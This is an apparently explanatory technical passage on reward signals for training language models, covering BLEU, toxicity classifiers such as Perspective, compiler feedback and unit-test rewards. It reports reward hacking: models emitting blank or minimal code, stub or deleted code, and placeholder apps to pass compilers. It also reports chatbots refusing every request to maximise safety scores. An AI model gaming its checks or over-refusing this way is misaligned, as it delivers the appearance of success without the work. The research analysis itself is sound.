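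Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms for BLEU's success where earlier attempts had failed. The starting model probably matters most. Paulus and colleagues' summarizer could raise its score with broken sentences, whereas a modern model's samples are nearly all fluent. Among fluent samples, the one that shares more phrases with a good answer tends to have the right facts and format. In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in two languages, and the answer with the higher BLEU score had the correct figure of 6.1 billion under the correct headings.

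Training on BLEU still had side effects. The smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word found in fewer than 1% of the reference answers, so the model can't have learned it directly from the reward. Chang and colleagues suspect that training amplified a latent tendency in the model. BLEU also agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics, where two correct answers may share almost no symbols.

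## Classifier scores as rewards for tone and toxicity in Quark

Unlike BLEU and ROUGE, a classifier doesn't need a reference text. People label a collection of texts once, for example as toxic or harmless, and a neural network learns to predict their labels from the words. It can then score any number of new texts.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) built a typical toxicity classifier in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained BERT, an early language model, on online comments to predict the share of annotators who had called each comment toxic. If three in ten had done so, the target was 0.3. The classifier was 96.8% accurate on comments held back from training.

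Researchers more often used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier run online by Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. An obvious but mild insult can therefore score higher than a veiled threat, so a model trained to lower the score is rewarded more for avoiding the insult.

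### Sorting texts into reward bands

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used Perspective's scores to retrain GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without a policy gradient. Quark repeats four steps:

1. The model writes continuations of many prompts, and the classifier scores each one. Here 1 means harmless and 0 means toxic.
2. A program sorts all the texts collected so far by score and cuts the list into bands of equal size. Lu and colleagues used five bands for toxicity.
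3. The model trains on texts from every band by ordinary next-token prediction, with an extra token before the prompt that names the text's band.
4. The model writes new continuations with the best band's token before each prompt. These join the pool, and the process returns to step 2.

After training, users get text that the model generated with the best band's token. With $r_k$ for the token of band $k$, $x$ for the prompt, $p_0$ for the original model and $p_\theta$ for the one in training, step 3 maximises the average over all bands of

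$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

where the second term is a KL penalty, computed at each token.

Suppose the prompt is "My neighbour came over and", there are three bands, and band 3 is the best. The model first writes the six continuations below. In the second round it writes six more, which score 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.93, 0.85 and 0.60.

| Continuation | Score | Band in round 1 | Band in round 2 |
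|---|---|---|---|
| brought us some soup | 0.95 | 3 | 3 |
| asked to borrow a ladder | 0.88 | 3 | 2 |
| talked about football for an hour | 0.81 | 2 | 2 |
| complained about our dog | 0.74 | 2 | 1 |
| made a fool of himself | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| proved he is a complete idiot | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |

The sentence about the ladder keeps its score but drops a band because higher-scoring sentences have joined the pool. The best band's token now marks better text than before, and the model uses that token to generate the next round.

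Only the order of the scores matters, so Quark needs no baseline, and a text with an extremely high score has no more influence than any other text in the top band. The model also learns from its low-scoring texts, as examples of what the lower bands contain. When Lu and colleagues trained on the best band alone, toxicity fell further, but the share of distinct word pairs in the output dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. Anyone who can insert the worst band's token can prompt the model for toxic text, so Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the lower bands' token parameters before releasing a model.

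### Toxicity, sentiment and repetition

For the toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues trained on 85,000 prompts from a collection known to elicit offensive text from language models. They tested on 10,000 other, harmless prompts, generating 25 continuations for each. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a larger GPT-2 model, so a low value suggests fluent writing. DExperts steers a model during generation with two extra models, one trained on toxic text and one on harmless text.

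| Model | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| PPO, same reward | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 |

Perspective supplied both the reward and these toxicity figures, so the human comparison is the only independent check. Three raters judged each pair of texts, which were generated from 100 of the prompts. They found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, with no preference in the rest. Quark and PPO tied, each judged less toxic in 12% of comparisons. Quark also tied with a model that had only been trained further on non-toxic text. Both ties appear in the paper's own table and contradict its claim that people rated Quark less toxic than every alternative. On story-writing prompts, which were not in the training data, raters did favour Quark over PPO, by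 15% to 8%.

The difference in human ratings looks small compared with the automatic test's drop from 52% to 3.5%, partly because that test counts the worst of 25 texts. Raters saw randomly drawn texts, and most of GPT-2's were already harmless.

Human ratings changed much more for sentiment, where the reward came from a small classifier trained on film reviews. After negative prompts, the classifier labelled none of GPT-2's continuations positive, compared with 47% of Quark's and 43% of PPO's. Raters found Quark's text more positive than GPT-2's in 58% of comparisons and less positive in 4%. Against PPO, the figures were 16% and 6%. When asked to continue a sentence comparing Americans with Western Europeans, the PPO model soon wrote "My first gripe with this film", which may reflect the classifier's training on film reviews.

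The third experiment used a formula in place of a classifier. GPT-2 tends to repeat itself when it always picks the likeliest next word. In one biography in the paper, an officer is promoted to lieutenant colonel every year from 1951 to 1963. Lu and colleagues calculated the share of distinct sequences among all the two-word sequences in a text, did the same for three-word and four-word sequences, and multiplied the three shares. "He was promoted and he was promoted" has four distinct two-word sequences out of six, four distinct three-word sequences out of five, and no repeated four-word sequences, so it scores 0.67 × 0.8 × 1 ≈ 0.53.

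With this reward, people's overall rating of the text rose from 1.96 to 2.77 on a five-point scale. Unlikelihood training, an existing method that directly lowers the probability of repeated words, scored 3.00 on its own. Combining the two raised the rating to 3.87, close to the 4.07 that raters gave the real Wikipedia text. The formula doesn't measure truth, however, and in the combined model's version of the biography, the officer marries in 1963, ten years after dying in 1953.

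### Learning to revise from scores and from edit histories

Quark trains the model that generates the text, but in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) left that model unchanged and trained a second one, the corrector, to rewrite its drafts. To get training examples without human-written corrections, they sampled many texts for the same prompt, scored them, and paired each text with every higher-scoring one. The corrector learned to produce the higher-scoring text from the lower-scoring one. They then added its rewrites to the pool to form new pairs.

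A good correction should also stay close to the draft. Training therefore picks a pair with a probability that grows with both the improvement and the similarity. With $v$ for the score, $s$ for a measure of similarity, and $a$ and $b$ for their weights,

$$P(y\to y')\;\propto\;\exp\big(a\,[v(y')-v(y)]+b\,s(y,y')\big)$$

The draft "proved he is a complete idiot" gets a classifier score of 0.07. "Brought us some soup" scores 0.95, but its similarity to the draft is 0.1. "Proved he is a decent cook" scores 0.93 and has a similarity of 0.7. If classifier score and similarity both have a weight of 1, training picks the phrase about the cook 64% of the time and the one about soup 36%.

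With up to three corrections, only 2.6% of prompts led to a toxic continuation, and perplexity was 11.8. Both figures are slightly better than Quark's, but Welleck and colleagues had no human ratings of toxicity, and Perspective was again used for both training and evaluation. A corrector trained on GPT-2's drafts also reduced GPT-3's rate from 18.2% to 2.5%. This was useful because outside researchers could use GPT-3 only through an interface and could not retrain it. Correction requires extra computation for every text.

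Perspective also gives separate scores for profanity, identity attacks and other kinds of toxicity. When Welleck and colleagues turned the highest of these scores into an instruction, such as "decrease toxicity in profanity", the toxicity rate fell from 2.6% to 2.0%. This is another small gain from feedback that identifies the fault, though it requires calling the classifier while the model is writing.

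Wikipedia's edit history already contains millions of before-and-after pairs, and no program has to score them. In *PEER*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about five million of these edits. The model reads a passage and some related documents, states a plan such as fixing the grammar, and then makes the edit. The plans came from the comments that editors leave with their changes. To remove vandalism and other poor work, Schick and colleagues discarded edits by bots and edits that other editors later reverted.

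Giving the model the editor's comment as a plan raised the share of Wikipedia passages on which it reproduced the human edit exactly from 18.0% to 23.1%. For sites with no edit history, Schick and colleagues trained a second model to undo edits, ran it on finished texts, and used the results as artificial rough drafts. On gardening questions from a web forum, this raised the share of matching changes from 4.4% to 8.1%.

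The best 3-billion-parameter version of PEER had an average SARI score of 43.6 over six editing tasks, compared with 39.4 for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model almost 60 times larger that was trained on instructions and answers people had written for that purpose. SARI compares the words a model adds, deletes and keeps with those in a human edit. Most of PEER's lead comes from one task, removing biased wording, which Wikipedia's editors do constantly. Without that task, the averages are 41.0 for PEER and 40.5 for InstructGPT, and InstructGPT scored higher on correcting grammar and simplifying sentences.

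A classifier can score any number of new drafts, but only for the property it was trained to detect. Edits improve whatever the editor noticed, such as a missing citation or a clumsy phrase. However, the number of edits is fixed, and they follow one website's habits.

### When the classifier is wrong

Welbl and colleagues tested what happens as toxicity scores approach zero. They applied three methods to a model with 1.4 billion parameters: removing high-scoring documents from its training data, discarding high-scoring outputs, and steering the model away from toxicity during generation. Together, the methods cut the share of harmless prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic from 44% to 1%. Human annotators also rated the detoxified models less toxic overall.

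After strong detoxification, annotators judged most of the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75 for toxicity to be harmless. An advertisement for lessons in double bass and bassoon scored 0.95, and a description of a beer with fennel pollen scored 0.90.

As a model's toxic output becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the texts a classifier flags. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If a fifth of the model's output is toxic, about 8% of the flagged texts are false alarms. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.5%, false alarms make up 82% of the flagged texts. Training past this point mostly teaches the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier mislabels as toxic.

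Those errors are unevenly distributed. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's outputs but in 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5. After the strictest filtering of the training data, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring outputs. One of the researchers read 50 continuations containing the word and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear.

Dialect has a similar effect. Perspective scored 27.9% of a sample of tweets in African-American English above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English. When Welbl and colleagues used such tweets as prompts for the filtered model, Perspective more often rated continuations of the tweets in African-American English as toxic, but human annotators found no clear difference.

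Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how detoxification damages language models. They used harmless tweets in African-American English, versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, and harmless tweets that mention minority identities. One steering method multiplied perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mention minority identities. Crowdworkers also found that detoxified models went off topic more when the prompt was in African-American English.

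Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and words for minority groups often appear in toxic comments because much real abuse targets those groups. The network learns to treat both the dialect and these words as signs of toxicity.

Neither group tested Quark or any other method that trains on rewards. The same mechanism should apply to Quark, since it would put a harmless sentence with a poor score into a low band, as it would any other low-scoring text. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases. A stronger KL penalty would not remove those biases, and in their tests it made the text more fluent but slightly more toxic.

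### Classifier rewards since 2025

Developers now apply safety rewards mainly to chatbots, which can most easily get a perfect score by refusing every request. One remedy is to reward different things for different prompts. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), a reward model scores each response for safety, usefulness and honesty. The reward prioritises safety when the prompt is harmful. When the prompt is benign, the reward uses a minimum, so a very safe but useless answer gets a low reward. The KL penalty applies only to benign prompts, where the original model's behaviour is worth keeping. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) also scores harmful and benign prompts differently, but uses GPT-4o as the judge instead of a classifier.

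Another remedy is to train on both the reward and recorded examples of better and worse answers. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) reports that training on a learned safety reward alone performed poorly, and that adding such preference data reduced reward hacking. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though, training on the preference data alone did slightly better than training on both.

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer family of safety classifiers, trained on 1.19 million examples in many languages. Language models supplied many of the labels by vote, with a small set of human labels as the reference, so these classifiers needed less one-off human labeling than earlier ones. To stop the classifier from relying on surface features, the team paired unsafe prompts with similar safe ones, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. The team reports that a model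 trained with the classifier's feedback became substantially safer and stayed helpful.

Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harm depends on context or policy. The team trained a strict and a lenient classifier and gave this label to texts on which the two disagreed. How the label is treated matters a great deal. The score below is F1, which combines the share of unsafe prompts that the largest model caught with the share of the prompts it flagged that were unsafe.

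| Benchmark | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |

The same classifier can perform well on one benchmark and only moderately on another, depending on whose definition of unsafe each benchmark uses. A developer who uses the classifier's labels as a reward has to choose one of those definitions.

Reward models still show dialect bias, but it is less predictable. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) extended the study of this bias from toxicity classifiers to 17 popular reward models. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) scored matched texts in standard and African-American English and found that every reward model it tested scored one dialect higher on some topics and the other higher on others. In one family of reward models, the average gap was 0.41 in favour of standard English when they were built on a base model, and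 0.19 in favour of African-American English when they were built on an instruction-tuned one. Words found only in African-American English scored higher on their own than words found only in standard English, so penalties for particular words can't explain the bias, and a corrected word list wouldn't remove it.

A classifier hosted by another organization can also become unavailable. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will shut down after December 31, 2026, with no direct help for users switching to another tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counted 241 research papers that used or examined it, including 61 that evaluated language models with it and 29 that filtered training data. From January 2027, nobody will be able to recompute the toxicity reward behind Quark or the self-corrector, or measure a new method with the same classifier.

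## Compiler verdicts in DrRepair and CompCoder

A compiler translates a program into a form that a machine can run, and it rejects any program that breaks the rules of the language. Unlike a toxicity classifier, it isn't trained on labelled examples, so labelling mistakes don't affect its verdicts. Most rejections come with an error message. Researchers have trained models on both the verdicts and the messages, and more recently have applied the language's rules while a model is generating code.

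### What a compiler can and cannot check

The compiler for a language such as C++ checks syntax, for example that every bracket closes. It also checks names, so a program can't use a variable it never declared. It checks types too, so an operation can't receive a kind of data it doesn't accept. The program below should read two words and print the longer one, but it has a type error.

```
 1  #include <iostream>
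 2  #include <string>
 3  using namespace std;
 4  int main() {
 5      char a, b;
 6      cin >> a;
 7      cin >> b;
 8      // print the longer word
 9      if (a.size() > b.size()) cout << a;
10      else cout << b;
11  }
```

The compiler reports the error "request for member 'size' in 'a', which is of non-class type 'char'" at line 9. A `char` is a single character and has no `size` member. The mistake is on line 5, which should read `string a, b;`. With that change alone, the program compiles and works.

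The program would also compile with `<` in place of `>` on line 9, but it would then print the shorter word. Only the comment on line 8 gives the program's purpose, and compilers ignore comments.

### Repairing programs from error messages

*Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* (Yasunaga and Liang, 2020) presented DrRepair, a neural network that learns to make repairs like this one, which is simplified from an example in the paper. The network reads the program and the first error message, estimates the probability that each line is the faulty one, and writes a replacement line.

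A programmer would get from line 9 to line 5 by looking up where `a` was declared. DrRepair instead uses what Yasunaga and Liang call a program-feedback graph. The graph contains the names in the code and the words quoted in the message (here `size`, `a` and `char`), and it links all occurrences of the same word to each other. Information about the `a` in the message can then pass directly to the `a` on line 5. On messages of this kind, adding the graph raised the share of correct single-line repairs from 37.9% to 56.9%.

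Yasunaga and Liang created training data by breaking working programs. They collected 310,000 C++ programs from a programming-contest site and wrote a script that damages each in one to five places by deleting, inserting or replacing punctuation, types, names or keywords. They based the mix of changes on real mistakes. Undeclared names account for 62% of the compiler errors that experienced developers make, while nearly half of beginners' errors are of the "expected ';'" type. Each damaged program that failed to compile became a training example, paired with its error message and the correct code, without a human label. This gave about 1.5 million examples.

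In use, DrRepair repairs one line, recompiles the program, reads the next error message and continues for up to five rounds. The main test used 6,971 student submissions in C that didn't compile.

| Version | Artificial errors: correct single-line repairs | Student programs that compile after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network, no error message | 70.8% | 34.0% |
| Basic network with the message | 70.9% | 62.5% |
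| With the graph | 74.8% | 66.4% |
| With the graph and the contest programs | 80.2% | 68.2% |

The best earlier system, which didn't use messages, had reached 45.3%. In the first two rows, the compiler's message made no difference on artificial errors but nearly doubled the success rate on students' own errors, so a test on artificial errors alone would not have shown its value. Yasunaga and Liang suggest that without the message, the network had learned superficial patterns in the artificial errors.

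A student program counts as repaired here once it compiles, even if it prints the wrong answer. A second task, translating pseudocode into C++, gives better evidence that the repairs are useful, because a program has to work to count as a success. With 100 attempts per problem, adding DrRepair to a standard search raised the success rate from 32.5% to 38.5% on one test set and from 51.0% to 57.0% on another. Current coding agents don't need a special graph, because they read error messages as ordinary text between attempts.

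### CompCoder's reward

Yasunaga and Liang argued that a model can learn much more from an error message than from a single compile-or-not reward. CompCoder shows how much a model can learn from that single reward. In *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from CodeGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on source code, and gave it two tasks: completing the last 25 to 45 tokens of a Python function, and writing a whole function from a description.

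CompCoder's generator was first trained on human-written examples in the usual way. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 if the finished program compiled and −1 if it didn't, minus a KL penalty. In a third stage, the generator wrote several candidates for each prompt, the compiler labelled them, and a small extra network, the discriminator, learned to predict those labels from the generator's internal state. The two networks trained together, so the generator also learned to represent the difference between code that compiles and code that doesn't. The second and third stages alternated. In use, CompCoder generates several candidates and returns the one the discriminator rates most likely to compile.

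Averaged over the completion lengths, the share of programs that compiled rose from 44.18% to 89.18%. The share rose from 70.3% to 96.2% for functions written from a description. The figures below are for completing 25 tokens. Edit similarity is based on how many single-character changes would turn the output into the reference, and identical text scores 100.

| Training | Compiles | Edit similarity |
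|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 46.84% | 64.47 |
| Discriminator in training | 64.88% | 65.46 |
| Reinforcement learning | 76.48% | 64.71 |
| Both | 83.14% | 64.43 |
| Both, and the discriminator picks the output | 94.48% | 64.53 |

The last step, picking the output with the discriminator, is hard to justify in practice. It added 11 points, but the compiler could have checked the same candidates and found one that compiles whenever one existed.

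CompCoder's output compiled twice as often but was no closer to the reference, so the figures don't show that it writes better programs either. That makes sense if most of the repairs were small, because a missing bracket can stop a program from compiling but changes only one character of the text being compared. A `<` where there should be a `>` also barely lowers the similarity score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that compilation doesn't guarantee correctness and name unit tests as the next step.

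For its compiler, CompCoder used codeop, a module in Python's standard library that checks whether text is valid Python without running it. Python looks up names and types only when a program runs, so codeop accepts a function that uses an undeclared variable or tries to get the size of a single number. A Python program with the same kind of mistake as the C++ example would have received +1.

### Why blank text compiles

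An empty file is valid Python, so codeop accepts it. In the completion task, if the partial function the model receives already compiles, adding a few spaces is enough to pass. Longer programs are riskier because one wrong token can stop them from compiling, so training on this reward encourages the model to write as little as possible.

Wang and colleagues noticed the problem and set a minimum output length, which was the number of missing tokens in the completion task and 96 tokens for whole functions. They also counted any output containing only whitespace as a failure. These rules still allow 96 tokens of pointless statements such as `x = 1`. The KL penalty and the rounds of ordinary training on human-written code guard against that, and the steady edit similarity suggests that they worked.

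The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which includes the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, shows what a compile-only reward can achieve. Suppose that for one prompt, 10% of the starting model's programs are correct, 40% compile but are wrong, and 50% don't compile.

| | Correct | Compiles but wrong | Doesn't compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 18% | 70% | 12% |
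| Best policy, β close to 0 | 20% | 80% | 0% |

All programs that compile earn the same reward, so there are still four wrong ones for every correct one. Correctness improves only because programs that don't compile disappear, so the gain can't exceed their share at the start. Without any penalty, a model that always returns a blank file earns as much as one that always writes correct programs. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, and its results can be better or worse.

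### Adding a comparison with reference code

In *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023) tried to provide feedback that the compiler doesn't, without writing tests. Their method, RLCF, trains a model on Java programs for which a human solution exists. If the model's program compiles, a second network compares it with the human solution, with neither labeled. The reward ranges from −1 to +1, depending on how strongly the network classifies the model's program as the human one.

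If the program doesn't compile, RLCF uses the position of the error. The paper's introduction describes a compiler check after every token, but most compilers can't process an incomplete program. RLCF therefore generates the whole program, cuts it off at the first error and assigns a reward of −1 there, so the code after the error isn't penalized. For example, if the program calls `content.append(...)` and `content` has no such method, the text ends at that call. The real mistake may be earlier, in the declaration of `content`, which stays in the training sample.

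Jain and colleagues also trained each model with the compiler's verdict as the only reward, using CodeRL's training method. The table shows how often each model's first attempt at a short Java problem compiled and passed its tests.

| Model and training | Compiles | Passes tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 60.68% | 4.54% |
| Compiler verdict only | 72.39% | 3.62% |
| RLCF | 71.82% | 5.08% |
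| CodeT5, 770 million parameters | 56.44% | 4.17% |
| Compiler verdict only | 61.65% | 4.15% |
| RLCF | 62.68% | 6.32% |

For CodeGen, both kinds of training raised the compile rate to about 72%, but the compile-only version passed fewer tests than before and the RLCF version passed more. These models were weak even for 2023, and some of the differences are under one percentage point. Still, neither model passed more tests after compile-only training, a comparison the CompCoder experiments lack. In one example, the task was to add three integers and print "bust" or "win", and the model with compile-only training wrote a nonsense program that passed every check. Training with the comparison network alone produced output that resembled the human solution but had trivial errors.

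### Compile-only rewards in 2026

Stronger models still learn to satisfy the compiler without doing the task. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write small web apps with React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. In one run, the reward came only from the compiler and a linter, a program that flags suspicious or untidy code. The model learned to write a header and a few labelled input boxes, followed by repeated or placeholder text. The compile rate rose to about 74%, but these apps opened as a blank page, and the visual quality of the output stopped improving. Quality improved again once a language model read the source code and scored how well the code did the task.

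A model repairing existing software can make it compile without fixing the fault, by deleting the code that causes the error, commenting it out, or replacing a function with a stub that does nothing. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, trained an agent on 1,110 failed builds from an internal build system, with no tests to run. When compilation was the only reward, the compile rate rose sharply early on and then fell back, and the agent made no more correct repairs than before.

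Li and colleagues then gave a repair half a point for compiling and another half if a language model judged it equivalent in function to the developer's fix. They also had a language model score each step the agent took. Together these changes raised the share of correct repairs on 400 other failures from 38.5% to 53.5%, where "correct" again means matching the developer's fix, not passing tests. The half point for compiling contributed little to this gain. Accuracy was 47.5% when they removed it and rewarded only complete repairs, compared with 48.0% for the version that kept it and had no step scores.

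### Enforcing types while the model writes

A developer can also apply the compiler's rules during generation, without any training. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) does this for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Earlier systems of this kind enforced only syntax, but syntax errors are about 6% of the compiler errors that models make in TypeScript, and the other 94% are type errors.

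Suppose the variable `num` holds a number and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` takes a string, so continuing with `, 10)` would be an error. The system sets the probability of that continuation to zero and samples again until it gets one that can still lead to a valid program, such as `.toString()`, which turns the number into a string. An ordinary compiler can't do this check because it rejects every unfinished program, so Mündler and colleagues had to write a checker that determines whether any ending would make the program valid. In this case, it searches for a chain of operations that turns a number into a string.

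The checker accepted the first token sampled 99.4% of the time, and generation took 39% to 52% longer on average. Compiler errors fell by 75% on one set of problems and 52% on another. Correctness improved much less, with an average relative gain of 3.5% when models wrote programs from scratch. Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest model in the test, went from 79.6% to 81.8% correct on the first set and from 76.3% to 76.6% on the second.

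The experiment's design favoured the method. The checker covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without its help and regenerated only the failures. A program that doesn't compile can't pass a test, so the second attempt could raise the score but not lower it.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same checker to every program from the first token, and it lowered the solve rate instead of raising it. Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.3% of the first set with the checker and 82.3% without it. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, solved 32.0% with it and 35.7% without it.

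The cause was that the checker rejected valid programs. It rejected 982 of the 4,231 programs by Gemma-2-2B that the real TypeScript compiler accepted. In one of them, the model calls a helper function, `isPalindrome`, before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the checker doesn't. Under the constraint, the model wrote `is` and then completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that checks whether a value is not a number. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model looped until it ran out of time.

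Biagiola and colleagues used a checker that covered the entire grammar of TOML, a simple format for configuration files. It raised correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model. When they removed features from the checker, correctness fell by as much as 97%.

Biagiola and colleagues also trained the models with a reward of 1 for any program the TypeScript checker accepted and 0 otherwise. On the first problem set, the checker then accepted 92% of the programs written without the constraint, up from 72%. But the share of problems that Gemma-2-2B solved without the constraint fell by 3.7 percentage points. The researchers attribute the drop to the reward, which favoured programs with correct types even when they gave wrong answers.

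### Rewards for single lines

Compiler errors usually include a line number, which Yang and colleagues used in the reward. The reported line gets the full penalty, and the lines one, two and three away get three quarters, half and a quarter of it. With these penalties, their model reached an 80% compile rate by about step 40 of training, while ordinary GRPO took until about step 90. They ran each version only once, and some of the penalised lines came from a linter and a language model, so the compiler's contribution is unclear.

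DrRepair's designers knew that the line named in an error message is not always the line at fault. In the C++ program above, the compiler reports the error on line 9, but the faulty declaration is on line 5, four lines earlier and just outside the range of the penalty. Line 9 would take the full penalty even though it is correct, and line 5 would take none.

*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes rewarding a coding agent for each step that reduces the number of reported problems. The agent does not get this reward if the set of inspected files has changed, so it cannot gain by checking less of the project. The proposed reward is added to one for finishing the task. Other systems place compilation on a longer scale. For example, *RLPF* (2026) ranks failures from no program at all, through failed compilation and crashes, to wrong output.

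The largest improvement with detailed rewards comes from robotics. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) combined a syntax checker, a linter and a robot simulator, and where possible assigned each problem these tools reported to the tokens responsible. Before training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote programs with Python errors for 77 of 80 robot tasks and solved none. After training, it wrote programs with Python errors for 11 tasks and solved 14. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 30 without this training. The researchers didn't test combining the same signals into one score for the whole program, so the experiment can't show how much the finer detail helped.

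### Where compiler feedback is still useful

The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward on running the code whenever tests or another reliable check exists. For common languages and short problems, a compile-only signal has little left to improve. Without constraints, 98.1% of Qwen2.5-32B's TypeScript programs on the first problem set compiled, so removing every remaining failure could add at most 1.9 percentage points to its score.

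Compiler feedback has more room to help in languages that are strict or rare. Mündler and colleagues cite tests on difficult problems in Rust, whose compiler also rejects many unsafe uses of memory. In these tests, 18% of programs by OpenAI's o1-mini failed to compile, as did 27% by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39% by DeepSeek R1. In OCaml and Haskell, which are scarce in training data, the failure rate was 40% to 60% for all models. These models are now old, and newer ones probably fail less often, but the same languages will probably remain harder. A Rust program that compiles has also passed far more checks than a program that codeop accepts, so successful compilation is a more informative reward in Rust.

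Hardware code is similar. Engineers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog, and a tool turns the description into a network of logic gates. The tool can reject a design that runs in a simulator but corresponds to no circuit. It can't check whether the circuit computes the right thing.

In projects without tests, compilation works best as a first filter. Li and colleagues' system compiles each repair before a language model compares it with the developer's fix. A repair that fails to compile gets zero immediately, which avoids a needless comparison and prevents the language model from approving code that can't run.

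## Unit-test results as a numerical reward in CodeRL

A program that should print the longer of two words but prints the shorter one can still compile and closely match the text of a correct solution. Running it on "cat" and "horse" exposes the mistake. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, cite three earlier studies that found very low correlation between text overlap and whether a program works. They accept BLEU, a measure of text overlap, for short code completions but not for whole programs, so they trained a model on unit-test results instead.

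CodeRL uses APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems from coding websites, half for training and half for testing. Each problem has about 21 tests and 23 correct solutions, and the average solution is 18 lines long. Problem statements often include a few example tests. The remaining tests are hidden from the model and determine whether its program counts as correct.

### From four outcomes to an update

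CodeRL turns a test run into one of four rewards:

$$r(y)=\begin{cases}-1.0 & \text{the program does not compile}\\ -0.6 & \text{it compiles but crashes or times out}\\ -0.3 & \text{it runs but fails at least one test}\\ +1.0 & \text{it passes every test}\end{cases}$$

As in self-critical captioning, the baseline is the reward of the program that the model generates by greedy decoding. The table gives the sampled program's reward minus this baseline for each pair of outcomes.

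| Sampled program | Greedy does not compile | Greedy crashes | Greedy fails a test | Greedy passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 0 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Crashes | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Fails a test | +0.7 | +0.3 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Passes | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.3 | 0 |

If the greedy program fails a test, a sample that passes scores 1.0 − (−0.3) = +1.3. If the greedy program doesn't compile, a sample that runs but gives a wrong answer scores −0.3 − (−1.0) = +0.7, so training makes a wrong program more likely. Le and colleagues intended this, because a model that can't yet solve a problem can at least learn to write something that runs.

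On average, a policy gradient favours any output whose reward is above the model's mean, whether or not it uses a greedy baseline. If 70% of samples don't compile and 30% fail a test, the mean is −0.79, and those that fail a test score 0.49 above it. As compile errors disappear, the mean approaches −0.3 and this advantage shrinks to zero. After that, the model can learn something new only from a passing program, and on a hard problem it may not generate one. Consistent with this, fewer of the trained model's programs failed to compile and more passed, but more also crashed.

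### The critic

A single reward for a whole program penalises its correct lines along with its faulty ones. Le and colleagues tried to assign credit more precisely with a critic, a smaller network that takes the problem and the program and predicts which of the four test outcomes the program produced. They trained it on sampled programs labelled with their actual outcomes and on known correct solutions labelled as passing.

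The critic also makes a prediction at each token. Let $q_t$ be the probability that it gives, at token $t$, to the outcome that actually occurred. With $y^s$ for the sampled program and $\hat y$ for the greedy one, the update follows

$$\big(r(y^s)-r(\hat y)\big)\sum_t q_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^s_t\mid y^s_{<t})$$

Suppose a sample fails a test that the greedy program passes, so the difference in reward is −1.3. If the critic assigns "fails a test" a probability of 0.2 at the tokens that read the input and 0.9 at a wrong comparison, the weights are −0.26 and −1.17, so the comparison gets most of the penalty.

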